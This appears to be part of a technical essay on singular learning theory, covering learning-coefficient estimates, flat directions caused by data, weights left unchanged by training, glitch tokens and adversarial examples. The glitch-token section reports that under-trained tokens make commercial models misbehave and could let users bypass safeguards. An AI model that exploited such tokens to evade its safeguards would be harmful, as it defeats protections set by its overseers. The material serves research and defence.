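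### Attention heads on GitHub code

Wang and colleagues studied an attention-only transformer with two layers of eight heads each, about 3 million parameters and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. They trained it for about 50,000 steps on part of the Pile. They label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head of the second layer.

They used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over the data, to find out what each head did. They picked the 1,000 tokens from 100,000 samples whose loss rose most and matched them against templates. Heads 1:6 and 1:7 were induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already appeared in the same text, so after "A B … A" they predict B. Most of the others were multigram heads, which help predict common token sequences such as "Chamber of Commerce", including some with gaps.

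Wang and colleagues then estimated each head's coefficient using the loss on GitHub code instead of the Pile. They correctly predicted that multigram heads would score lower on code, where many of their phrases are rare, and that induction heads would score higher, because code repeats variable names and syntax.

The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had almost identical estimates on the Pile at the end of training, but on code the estimate for 1:6 was clearly higher. This suggested that 1:6 had specialised in patterns common in code. Ablation supported this. Removing 1:6 hurt performance most on repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters, while the examples most affected by removing 1:7 looked less like syntax.

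Judging by the GitHub estimates, head 1:7 also seemed to form several thousand steps before head 1:6. To check this, Wang and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, which becomes more negative as a network makes better use of earlier text. When they ablated 1:7, this score dropped at about the time the GitHub estimate for 1:6 peaked, and when they ablated 1:6, it dropped at about the time the estimate for 1:7 peaked.

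Ablation changes activations and SGLD changes weights, so the two methods could have disagreed. Their agreement is good evidence that the estimates detected a real difference between the heads. Other checks were weaker. The trace of the Hessian on GitHub code was too noisy to be conclusive. Wang and colleagues also trained three more networks, but two of them developed only one induction head, so only the remaining network could have repeated the split between induction heads.

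They estimated the whole network's learning coefficient on many other datasets, including children's stories, Wikipedia text, scientific abstracts and several human languages. During training, these estimates followed almost the same curve as those on the Pile, shifted up or down. Only the curves for programming languages had a different shape. Among the abstracts, mathematics gave the highest values, followed by computer science, physics and economics.

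Changing how often inputs occur leaves the exact λ unchanged if w* reproduces the truth and the two distributions have the same support. (There are only finitely many token sequences of a given length, so the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities is bounded on that support.) Such differences in the estimates therefore don't by themselves show that λ differs, or that there are fewer flat directions on mathematics than on economics. Code and English overlap heavily. If every sequence that can occur in one can also occur in the other, however rarely, the estimates differ either because the tolerance is finite or because w* does not fit both sources.

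Finite tolerance alone can produce a large difference. Suppose a direction has curvature 20 on the Pile because of one phrase, and the phrase is ten times rarer in code, so its curvature there is 2. With nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the direction contributes 0.375 to the estimate on the Pile and 0.115 on code, although it contributes ½ to λ on both. Raising nβ can test for this. At nβ = 3,000 the contributions would be 0.498 and 0.484, whereas a direction exactly flat on code would still contribute nothing there. In practice, a larger nβ needs smaller steps, and very rare phrases would still look absent.

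The results on heads are just as useful under the finite-tolerance reading, because a head whose weights can move a long way with little effect on the loss on code is less important for code, whether or not λ differs. But the GitHub experiment doesn't show that the absence of some input makes any direction flat.

### When the weights are not at a minimum

Wang and colleagues also took the targets from another model. They trained a one-layer transformer M, which can predict simple multigrams but has no second layer to combine the outputs of its heads. They then scored the two-layer network by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from M's predictions to the network's, instead of on the real next token. This changes the distribution of targets given a context, q(y|x), but keeps the same contexts.

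Early in training, the heads' estimates on this loss resembled those on the Pile. Between 6,500 and 8,500 steps, the estimates on this loss began to fall relative to the Pile estimates, and multigram heads in the first layer were among those whose estimates fell most. Wang and colleagues took this to mean that these heads were shifting from simple multigrams to supporting the second layer.

Several further experiments fit that account. At 8,500 steps, ablating head 0:7 mainly affected fragments of words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient", but by the end of training it mainly affected brackets and other delimiters. Another experiment ablated the output of the first-layer multigram heads only where it fed into head 1:5, which closes brackets. Later in training, this raised the loss on nested brackets, but it had only a small effect on unnested brackets by the end.

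But the estimates may fall for another reason. Once the two-layer network has learned patterns that M cannot predict, w* is probably no longer near a minimum of the loss measured against M. Some changes to the weights then lower that loss, and SGLD will find them.

We can calculate the effect for one direction with slope a and curvature s, where moving by δ changes the loss by aδ + ½sδ². Write P = nβs + γ and r = nβs/P. The direction's contribution to the estimate is

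½r − (1 − r/2)·(nβa)²/P.

When a = 0, this is the earlier formula. Since r lies between 0 and 1 for non-negative s, any slope lowers the contribution. With nβ = 30, γ = 200 and s = 6.7, the contribution is ¼ at zero slope and becomes negative once the slope exceeds about 0.38. Enough directions with negative contributions make the whole estimate negative, although a true λ is never negative. A less extreme slope can be more misleading, because the estimate stays positive and looks like a small coefficient. The lower values against M may therefore partly reflect slope. The ablations support the account of the circuit either way, because they do not depend on the estimates.

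*Structural Inference* (2025) suggests a way to reduce the problem by shifting the data only slightly. It defines a component's susceptibility by how its expected loss responds to a small change in the data distribution, and relates this to the rate of change of the restricted LLC. If w* is a minimum on the original data, a small shift produces a slope proportional to the shift. The formula above squares this slope, so the slope does not affect the first derivative at zero shift.

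For larger changes in the data, the behavioural loss is a better remedy. It compares the perturbed network with the original one, so w* is an exact minimum for any inputs. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) similarly uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to study networks far from any minimum of the training loss. The drawback is that the coefficient then describes how tightly the inputs constrain the network's current behaviour, including its mistakes.

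Ji and colleagues measured Pythia-1B this way on strings of nested brackets. They treated each of its 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs (the other main kind of transformer layer) as a separate component, at 154 training checkpoints. They knew from interventions which components took part in closing brackets. From one checkpoint to the next, changes in a component's total curvature on these inputs correlated with changes in the effect of removing it (median partial rank correlation 0.51). But most of this correlation came from a trend shared across the model, so a rise in curvature was weak evidence about any particular component.

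### Experiments that train a new network for each task

A simpler approach is to train again on more varied data. In one experiment on MNIST digits, a fully connected network and a convolutional one, each with about 120,000 parameters, learned nine versions of the task. The first used the digits 0 and 1, the next added 2, and so on up to all ten. Every version had the same number of training examples. Averaged over five runs, the estimated LLC rose roughly linearly with the number of labels, and it was usually lower for the convolutional network. The sampler was sensitive to its settings and sometimes gave negative or very large estimates.

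The experiment doesn't show that more varied images caused the rise, because each added digit also adds a class to tell apart. In the softmax example from the previous section, the number of curved directions was proportional to C − 1 for C classes, so adding labels can raise λ even if the images stay the same. The trained weights also differed between versions. To isolate the effect of the inputs, one could train a single network on all ten digits and compute its behavioural loss on subsets of them.

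In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) reports three experiments of this kind with simpler models. The first used 500 points to fit polynomials of degrees 1 through 1,000, with inputs restricted to [−1, 1], [−0.75, 0.75] or [−0.5, 0.5]. The estimated learning coefficients were below half the number of polynomial coefficients on all three intervals, and lower on narrower ones. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs creates singularities, because different polynomials can agree on an interval.

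That explanation cannot be right, because a degree-d polynomial model has the same λ on every interval, here (d + 1)/2. Narrowing the interval only lowers the curvature, as with the parabola in the previous section. For degrees of 500 and above, the finite sample also contributes to the flatness, because 500 points cannot determine more than 500 coefficients. The experiment therefore shows that a narrow range of inputs can make the loss nearly flat, but it provides no evidence of a lower λ.

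The second experiment trained linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r hidden units. If the target has rank r and the inputs span the input space, the learning coefficient is λ = r(200 − r)/2 = 100r − 0.5r². Lakkapragada's fit was 87.3r − 0.43r² plus a constant, so the estimates followed the shape of the predicted curve but were about an eighth too low. The input distribution stayed the same, so this experiment only checks the estimator.

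The third experiment varied the dimension of the data. The inputs were random points in an r-dimensional subspace of a 100-dimensional space. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, compressed each point to r numbers and then expanded it back to 100. Its layers had 100, 128, r, 128 and 100 units. The estimated LLC rose almost linearly with r (R² = 0.998).

The rise in the LLC could come from inputs that fill more of the space or from the network, which grew along with the data. Raising r by one leaves 128 fewer free directions in the first layer, as the first-layer reduction predicts, but it also adds 256 weights around the narrow middle layer. Varying the dimension of the data while keeping the middle layer's width fixed would separate the two effects.

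### Widening the inputs at fixed weights

The cleanest test holds w* fixed and adds inputs. Let q be the training inputs and let r be some other distribution of inputs. Mix them to get q′ = (1 − α)q + αr, where α lies strictly between 0 and 1. The behavioural loss is never negative on any input, so with K and K′ for its values on q and q′,

K′(w) ≥ (1 − α)K(w).

Every setting with K′ < ε therefore has K < ε/(1 − α). The low-loss region on q′ lies inside a low-loss region on q, so λ(w*; q′) is at least λ(w*; q). Widening the inputs can remove flatness but can't add it. The value of α doesn't affect the exact coefficient, because changing it only reweights the inputs.

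Both facts depend on keeping the original inputs in the mixture. Wang and colleagues replaced the Pile with GitHub code, which may add some constraints and remove others, so their estimates could rise or fall. A mixture of the two would have tested the effect of widening the data distribution.

The linear network BAx from earlier sections, which has ten inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, illustrates the test. Its global learning coefficient was 2.5 for inputs in a 3-dimensional subspace and 6 for inputs that fill all ten dimensions. The same weights can give both values.

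Suppose only x₁, x₂ and x₃ vary in training. Suppose also that hidden unit 1 copies x₁, hidden unit 2 copies x₂, the first output copies hidden unit 1, and the second output is zero. The network then computes (x₁, 0), A has rank two on the data, and B has rank one.

The rank of the Jacobian is the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can change the outputs. If d input coordinates vary:

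- Changing the weights into hidden unit 1 can add any multiple of each varying coordinate to the first output, which gives d ways.
- Changing the weights into hidden unit 2 does nothing, because B ignores that unit.
- Changing the weights into the first output can add multiples of x₁ and x₂ to it, which the first row of A could do already.
- Changing the weights into the second output can add multiples of x₁ and x₂ to it, which gives two new ways.

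The rank is d + 2, which is 5 for d = 3 and 12 for d = 10. Half the rank is 2.5 and 6, respectively.

Ji and colleagues prove that λ is half the Jacobian's rank if the rank is constant near w*. The rank is not constant here, because a tiny change can make B invertible, which raises the rank to 2d. We can still justify halving the rank at w* by describing all the perfect solutions nearby. The second row of B must be zero. Its first row can be any (p, q) with p near 1 and q near 0, and the second row of A can be any vector a₂ near its value at w*. The first row of A must then be (e₁ − q·a₂)/p, where e₁ is the vector that picks out x₁. These solutions form a smooth surface of dimension d + 2. The loss depends on 2d + 4 parameters, so the surface has d + 2 fewer dimensions than the space of those parameters. The upper and lower bounds on λ from the section on hidden layers therefore both equal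 (d + 2)/2.

We can also restrict the weights.

| Weights that can move | Three inputs vary: rank | λ | Ten inputs vary: rank | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 3 | 1.5 | 10 | 5 |
| B only | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Both | 5 | 2.5 | 12 | 6 |

Widening the inputs raises λ by 3.5, all of it from A. The seven weights from x₄, …, x₁₀ into hidden unit 1 are no longer flat directions. The weights from the same inputs into hidden unit 2 remain flat, so their flatness is computation-induced. The table also shows that the coefficients of components do not add up to the coefficient of the whole. The components' coefficients, 5 and 2, sum to 7, but the coefficient of the whole is 6, because A and B can change the first output in the same way. For the same reason, one should not add Wang and colleagues' estimates for separate heads.

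An SGLD estimate could miss the change. Suppose the added inputs make up 1 per cent of the mixture and each of x₄, …, x₁₀ has variance one in them, so that the seven directions have curvature 0.01. In the quadratic approximation, the estimate would rise by about 0.005 instead of 3.5 with nβ = 30 and γ = 200, and by 3.2 with nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1. It is therefore better to make the new inputs common, even though α has no effect on λ, and to compute the Jacobian's rank where the network is small enough.

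Another option is to take the gradients from the training inputs and record the losses on the wider ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* already separates the two sets of data in this way, for a different purpose. If a direction has curvature s on the training inputs and s′ on the wider ones, its contribution becomes

½ · nβs′/(nβs + γ).

At nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, a direction with s = s′ = 1 contributes almost ½, while a direction with s = 0 and s′ = 1 contributes 500, because the training data does not constrain the weight but the loss on the wider inputs depends on it. The result no longer estimates λ, but it makes data-induced flatness much easier to see. For a network that is not quadratic, samples so far from w* may provide little information about its neighbourhood.

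No version of the test determines which inputs to add. In the linear network, letting x₄ also vary gives λ = 3, and each further coordinate adds ½. For an image classifier, one could add photographs of other objects or images of random pixels, and for a language model, text in other languages or random tokens. A direction might stay flat on the natural inputs but not on the random ones. Using the maximum rank R_max, which Bona-Pellissier and colleagues estimate, avoids the choice, but R_max also covers inputs nobody would ever give the network.

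It is reasonable to name the added inputs with every result and to widen the set in stages, to see at which stage each flat direction disappears. In ReLU networks, the added inputs also need to turn units on and off in new combinations. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* shows why. For most settings of the weights, once a batch contains a simplex of points (one more point than there are input dimensions) inside a region where the network is linear, more points from that region do not raise the rank.

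## What happens to weights the training data never exercises

A weight's final position along a flat direction depends on where it started and how the optimiser moved it, since the training loss does not determine it. That position can affect the output when the network receives an input unlike those in the training data.

### Updates lie in the span of the inputs

For a fully connected layer with weights W, the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss on one example as δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and δ is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's pre-activations. Each row of this gradient is therefore a multiple of x. If no input has a component along some direction v, then δxᵀv = 0 on every example, and gradient descent never changes Wv. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) builds a training method on this fact and notes that the fact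 holds for any fully connected layer, with that layer's inputs as x.

Mini-batches and momentum don't change this, because they only combine gradients from different examples and steps. For linear regression, *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) points out that such methods, when started from zero, reach the solution with the smallest norm, which has no component in the unused directions. Neural networks start from random weights, so the first layer's component in those directions is still random after training.

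Suppose the linear model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on data in which x₂ is always zero, and w₂ starts at 0.3. Gradient descent can fit w₁ perfectly while w₂ stays at 0.3, so the trained model outputs 0.3 on the input (0, 1). Another random seed would change this output but not the outputs on the training data.

When features are redundant rather than absent, the individual weights move, but one combination of them stays fixed. If two features are always equal, their weights into a unit receive equal updates, so the difference between the weights keeps its initial value. If a feature always equals 1, its weight into a unit and that unit's bias also receive equal updates, so their difference stays fixed too.

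A hidden layer's inputs change as the earlier layers learn, so a direction that no activation uses at the end of training may have been in use at step 1,000. The component of W along that direction can then be left over from earlier in training rather than from the initial weights.

Input directions with very little variance behave much like unused ones unless training is very long. In linear regression with a learning rate of 0.01, the error along a direction of variance 10⁻⁶ shrinks by only 0.1 per cent in 100,000 steps.

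### Weight decay and Adam

Most large networks are trained with weight decay, which multiplies the weights by 1 − ηρ at every step, where η is the learning rate and ρ is the decay strength. If the learning rate is constant, the weights' component along a direction with no gradient from the data falls to (1 − ηρ)^T of its initial value after T steps. With η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and ρ = 0.1, about 74 per cent remains after 10,000 steps and about 5 per cent after 100,000. If the learning rate instead falls linearly to zero over those 100,000 steps, its average is halved and about 22 per cent remains.

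Weight decay moves the weights along a flat direction but leaves the data loss just as flat there, so λ does not change. Including the penalty ½ρ‖w‖² in the loss would change λ, because it adds curvature ρ in every direction.

The optimiser Adam can change combinations of weights that have no effect on the network's output on the training data. It divides each weight's averaged gradient by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient, so its steps need not lie in the span of the inputs. Suppose every input is a multiple of (1, 2). Gradient descent changes (w₁, w₂) only by multiples of (1, 2), so 2w₁ − w₂ keeps its initial value. Adam's first step changes both weights in the same direction by about the learning rate η, so 2w₁ − w₂ also changes by about η.

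*On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) analyses the error outside the span of the data for close relatives of Adam. With a separate scale for each weight, as in RMSProp and the usual form of AdaGrad, this error grows during training and then levels off. AdaGrad with a full scaling matrix stays in the span, as gradient descent does.

If the unused direction is a coordinate axis, as with a pixel that is always blank or a token that never occurs, the weight's gradient is always zero, so Adam's step is zero too. When two features are identical, the unused direction is the difference between their weights. Adam doesn't change this difference, because both weights have the same gradient history and receive the same scaled steps.

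For Adam, the figures above assume decoupled decay, which shrinks the weights directly. If the penalty is added to the loss instead, Adam rescales its gradient, which cancels most of the effect of ρ. A weight of 0.03 that gets no other gradient then loses most of its size within a few hundred steps at η = 3 × 10⁻⁴, for any ρ large enough that the penalty's gradient isn't negligible.

### Blank pixels

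The 60,000 images in the MNIST training set are scaled to a standard size and centred in a fixed frame (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). Centring leaves many border pixels blank. In Cook (2018), *Warning message while training the Model*, a user received a warning about constant inputs in a set of 42,000 MNIST images because some pixels were zero in all of them. The warning lists at least 14 such pixels. In a first layer with 1,000 units, at least 14,000 of the 784,000 weights, or 1.8 per cent, would be attached to these pixels. The number for the full training set may differ, because a pixel that is blank in these 42,000 images could be marked in others.

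Adding a little noise to the data constrains weights that the data would otherwise leave free. *MNIST Dataset* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the data with independent noise of variance 0.01 in every pixel, which makes it usable with a statistical model that cannot handle constant pixels. In linear regression, noise of variance s in an otherwise blank pixel adds ½sw² to the loss, where w is the pixel's weight. This equals the penalty from weight decay of strength s, so the model learns to ignore the pixel.

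### Tokens that hardly occur in training

A tokenizer splits a language model's input text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers build the tokenizer separately from the model, often using a smaller and different collection of text, so its vocabulary can contain tokens that the model rarely or never sees in training. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space. When such tokens make a model misbehave, people call them glitch tokens.

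The vector that the first layer stores for a token is its input embedding. If the token never appears in the text, this vector receives no gradient. The token also has an output row e, which the model uses to score it as a possible next token. If h is the model's final hidden vector, the score is e·h, and the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities. For a token with probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to e is

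(p − t)h,

where t is 1 if this token is the correct continuation and 0 otherwise. For a token that never occurs, t is always 0, but p is always positive. Every training position therefore pushes e away from h, however slightly.

If a token never appears in the training data, the loss is exactly flat with respect to its input embedding but not its output row. The loss keeps falling as the token's score goes to minus infinity, so without weight decay there is no minimum for the output row to reach. The curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the token, so the direction becomes nearly flat once p is tiny. Tied embeddings use the same vector for input and output, so they receive this output gradient even though the token never appears in the input.

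Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, use both facts to find under-trained tokens. In models with separate input embeddings, they look for unusually short embeddings. In tied models, they use the output rows. Training pushes all the unused rows away from similar vectors h, so these rows point in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the rows of tokens known to be unused and rank the other tokens by how closely their rows align with that average.

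Land and Bartolo then tested the top 2 per cent of candidates with three prompts that lead a model to repeat the token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1 per cent every time. For OLMo v1.7, whose training data is open, the measures correlated strongly with how often each token occurred in that data, across ten orders of magnitude. When they tested all 49,575 of this model's eligible tokens, they confirmed 191, of which 175 were in the top 2 per cent.

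| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 |

The first four rows are the most informative about causes. GPT-NeoX and OLMo use the same tokenizer, built from the Pile. GPT-NeoX also trained on the Pile and has 10 confirmed tokens, while OLMo trained on other data and has 178. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but trained on different text. It has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", which was not confirmed in GPT-2. The models also differ in other ways, but a mismatch between the tokenizer's data and the model's data explains the pattern well.

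The embeddings also fit the predictions about weight decay. The first version of OLMo used no weight decay, and the lengths of its unused embeddings were not near zero. OLMo v1.7 applies decay to embeddings, and the lengths of its unused embeddings are near zero. GPT-NeoX and the related Pythia models apply decay only to weights that take part in the current step, so decay is never applied to their unused embeddings, which are short but not close to zero.

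Without such details, embedding length is weaker evidence. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* examines an open-weight model and interprets about 936 very short embeddings as belonging to tokens that never occurred in training. That is about 0.5 per cent of the 201,088-token vocabulary listed in OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation. A commenter objected that the argument assumes the embeddings are untied and subject to decoupled weight decay, and that embedding length depends on several factors.

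These tokens can strongly affect a model's behaviour. Land and Bartolo asked commercial models to copy strings that contained them. OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o failed on many of these strings. They either wrote something else and then could not distinguish it from the original, or fell into repetition. One token in GPT-4o's vocabulary seemed to make the model stop generating text. Land and Bartolo warn that users could exploit such tokens to bypass a model's safeguards.

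Later detection methods rely less on embeddings. *GlitchMiner* (2024) searches for tokens that leave a model most uncertain about what to predict. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) asks a model to repeat every token in its vocabulary, spell it, and count its characters. It defines a glitch token as one for which the model fails any of these tasks. By this definition, the paper found 22,026 glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, or 17.17 per cent of the vocabulary, and 29,451 in Qwen3.8-27B, or 11.86 per cent.

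The first figure is about 40 times what Land and Bartolo confirmed for Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. The stricter definition of success probably explains most of the difference. A model can be trained on a token millions of times and still get its number of letters wrong, since the training text rarely spells the token out letter by letter. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes glitch tokens to under-representation in the training text, but that explanation fits Land and Bartolo's tokens much better than it fits all 22,026.

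Tang and colleagues also repaired glitch tokens without changing any weights, by replacing each one with shorter tokens that spell the same text. In one example, a model described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts, but correctly identified it as an icon library when the string contained a space. The replacements fixed 85.10 per cent of glitch tokens on average across ten models, so the rest of the network can often handle the same text through other embeddings. But shorter tokens also make spelling and counting easier, so a successful repair does not prove that the original embedding was under-trained.

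### Sensitivity outside the data subspace

For inputs that vary continuously, unlike tokens, *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves that random weights left over from initialization can make a classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples. These are inputs changed slightly to make a network misclassify them.

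Their network computes

N(x) = Σ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x)

with m hidden units, and the sign of N(x) is the predicted class. The d entries of each wᵢ start as independent Gaussians with variance 1/d. Each output weight uᵢ is 1/√m or −1/√m at random and stays fixed. Gradient descent trains only the first layer, on inputs from a linear subspace that leaves ℓ dimensions unused. The number of training examples and their arrangement within the subspace don't matter.

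The first theorem concerns the gradient of N with respect to the input. At a point x₀ in the subspace, the part of this gradient that points out of the subspace is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over the k active units, where ŵᵢ is the unused part of wᵢ. Training never updated these unused parts, and they did not affect which units became active. The sum is therefore a Gaussian vector with ℓ independent entries of variance k/(md), and its length is typically about √(kℓ/(md)). Melamed and colleagues prove that this length is at least √(kℓ/(2md)) with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16).

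For example, suppose the inputs have 784 coordinates but fill only 28 dimensions, and half the units are active. The typical length is then about 0.69, and the guaranteed minimum is 0.49. More training examples from the same subspace would not reduce this minimum.

A large gradient suggests that small changes can alter the output, but it doesn't guarantee that the predicted class will change, because units switch on and off along the way. The second theorem deals with this. If ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), then with high probability some perturbation z outside the subspace flips the sign of N(x₀), and its length is at most

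8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ is the number of active units whose output weights oppose the current prediction. Apart from its sign, the direction of z is the same for every x₀, so one direction works against the whole dataset.

The condition on ℓ is strict. With d = 784 and ℓ = 756, it allows at most three hidden units. A hidden layer of 100 units would need about 64,000 unused dimensions. At that size, if a quarter of the units are active and oppose the prediction, a perturbation of length 45 can flip an output of 1. For comparison, an input with all coordinates about 1 has length 250. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation of their proof, and their experiments support that view.

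In the simplest experiment, a ReLU network with 100 hidden units and two trainable layers learned to classify seven points on the line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). With standard initial weights, the decision boundary passed close to the points on either side of the line. Dividing the initial weights by 3 or adding a penalty on squared weights moved the boundary much further from the points in the direction perpendicular to the line. A five-layer network gave similar results.

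In a larger experiment, Melamed and colleagues trained a three-layer network on each of two datasets. One contained random points on a sphere in a 28-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space, and the other contained MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. They divided the initial first-layer weights by various factors before training, then attacked the trained network at 200 points. With smaller initial weights, attacks needed larger changes to succeed when they were confined to the unused directions or free to use any direction, but attacks within the data subspace were almost unaffected. This is good evidence that leftover weights caused the difference, since a general gain in robustness would also have made attacks within the subspace harder.

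The same two remedies, smaller initial weights and weight decay, also follow from the theory. If the initial weights have standard deviation β, the gradient out of the subspace is at most β√(2kℓ/m) with high probability, and weight decay multiplies this bound by (1 − ηρ)^T. When the subspace is known exactly, it is simpler to project each wᵢ onto it after training, which sets every ŵᵢ to zero without changing any output on the data.

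Real images also vary slightly outside the subspace that contains most of their variance. Melamed and colleagues report that 86 principal components capture 90 per cent of the variance in MNIST and 153 capture 95 per cent. Most of the remaining components have small but nonzero variance, so their weights still receive gradients. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) derives these gradients for logistic regression when the inputs vary slightly off the main data manifold. The gradients depend on the average off-manifold component of each class. If the two averages differ, training will put weight on the direction in which they differ because it helps separate the classes. A small change in that direction can then fool the classifier by exploiting something it learned rather than leftover noise.

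*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reuses Melamed and colleagues' result that the unused parts of the weights stay fixed during training. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) computes a small subspace of inputs from the trained network. Removing the part of each adversarial perturbation that lay in this subspace cut the attack's success rate from 28.01 to 9.20 per cent, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension cut it only to 25.42 per cent. The effective perturbations were therefore concentrated in a few directions. Either learned features or weights that training left unchanged could produce this concentration, and comparing the subspace with the variance of the training inputs would help to tell them apart.

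### Does weight decay make free weights harmless?

Free weights may affect a network's outputs on inputs outside the training data, but Bushnaq and colleagues reply that modern training usually includes weight decay. Rotating the axes of a layer's input doesn't change the sum of squared weights, so one can choose axes along the principal components of the activations. Weights on a component with zero variance don't improve the fit, so decay pushes them towards zero. If later inputs vary along that component, the variation will have little effect on the network's outputs.

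This correctly describes where decay leads, but the network has to train for long enough to get there. For d = 784, Melamed and colleagues' bound on the gradient falls to 1/√d, or about 0.036, once the unused weights have shrunk to 2.5 per cent of their initial size. At η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and ρ = 0.1, that takes about 123,000 steps. A fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps at the same settings would shrink them by only 3 per cent. Decay must also apply to the unused weights, and the first version of OLMo did not apply it to the embeddings.

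Even after unlimited weight decay, a network that ignores an input component absent from training may not give a sensible answer. Suppose two features are always equal in training and the model needs a total weight of 1 on them. Weight decay drives each weight to 0.5, where the sum of squares is smallest. If the second feature later drops from 1 to 0 while the first stays at 1, the output falls from 1 to 0.5. The network has ignored the new component, which is the difference between the two features, but the correct answer might be 1 or 0, and the training data can't determine which.

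Unused tokens are a harder case for the reply. An image with an unfamiliar component usually has a familiar part that the network can still process, but an unused token's embedding consists entirely of the component that decay removes. A network that ignores this component, however small it is, loses its only information about which token it has read, so it cannot repeat the token.

Some architectures also undo part of the shrinkage. Many language models rescale each vector before the first attention layer, dividing it by √(a + 10⁻⁵), where a is the average of its squared entries. If the entries start at about 0.02 and decay to 5 per cent of that, the rescaled vector is still about 30 per cent as long as it was before the decay.

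### How much of a large model's flatness has this cause

Tokens give the clearest count of free weights. Each input embedding in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers, so if all 556 confirmed tokens had never occurred in training, about 2.3 million weights would be free, or 0.03 per cent of the model's 8 billion parameters. The number of exactly free weights is probably lower, because tokens that occurred even a few times received gradients.

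Weights alone give ambiguous evidence in hidden layers, which contain far more parameters. One could compare a model's initial and final weights along the directions in which its activations vary least. If the weights had changed only by the weight-decay factor (1 − ηρ)^T, gradients probably had little effect on them. But Adam can move weights along an unused direction, so a mismatch would not show that the data had exercised it. A match would not show that inputs were missing either. If a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights receive no gradient on any input, and weight decay shrinks them just as it shrinks the weights from a blank pixel.

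Unexpected behaviour on unusual inputs is also ambiguous evidence, since it can come from learned features as well as from leftover weights. Testing a wider range of inputs while keeping the weights fixed is more direct. One sentence containing an unused token is enough to test that token, but there is no comparable way to know which inputs to try for a hidden layer in a large model.

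## Whether flatness caused by data counts as learned structure

Even if we could trace every flat direction in a network to its cause, we would still have to decide whether the ones caused by the data belong in a description of what the network learned. Some researchers in singular learning theory have good reasons to include them, while others want to remove them before interpreting a network.

### The case for including it

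A network has a learning coefficient λ only relative to a data distribution, and missing inputs lower λ just as other causes of flatness do. This matters in practice because a Bayesian learner's excess error after n examples is about λ/n, as Murfet tells Filan in *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. In the earlier linear regression with 1,000 features, λ is 500 if the inputs fill the whole space and 50 if they fill a 100-dimensional subspace. After 10,000 examples, the excess error on new inputs is about 0.05 in the first case and 0.005 in the second.

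The error is lower because the inputs vary less, which leaves less to learn. The 900 free weights don't affect it. If we describe each input by its 100 coordinates within the subspace and fit a model with only 100 weights, λ is still 50 and the error is still 0.005.

For neural networks, λ/n may also be a poor guide at realistic values of n. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* argues that even in a clean singular model, the limit applies only once the amount of data is roughly exponential in the size of the model.

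A broader argument also supports including data-induced flatness. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hold that structure in the data shapes the loss, which shapes the mechanisms inside the network. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) also presents the theory as a way to relate data to a model's internal structure. Wang and colleagues relied on this connection when they used estimates on GitHub code to distinguish two attention heads that looked alike on the Pile. It would be odd to subtract the effect of the data before trying to learn what a component does with certain data.

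An earlier post by Hoogland, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, makes the stronger claim that more degenerate solutions correspond to simpler functions, which generalise better. The main text attributes the set of minimum-loss weights to the network's internal symmetries, and a footnote adds the true distribution as another cause. When the data causes the flatness, a more degenerate solution isn't necessarily a simpler function. If x₂ is always zero, the functions x₁ and x₁ + 1,000x₂ have the same loss and the same λ. Here λ is low because the data doesn't constrain the weight on x₂, so a low λ doesn't show that the network ignores x₂.

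### Choosing data to select an algorithm

If data shapes internal structure through the geometry of the loss, we should be able to choose data that produces a structure we want. Wang and Murfet try this in *Patterning*. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. The training data left out strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order, such as "))((". Two rules therefore fit every training example: Nested, which accepts only properly nested strings, and Equal-Count, which only checks that the two totals match. Nested rejects the held-out strings, while Equal-Count accepts them.

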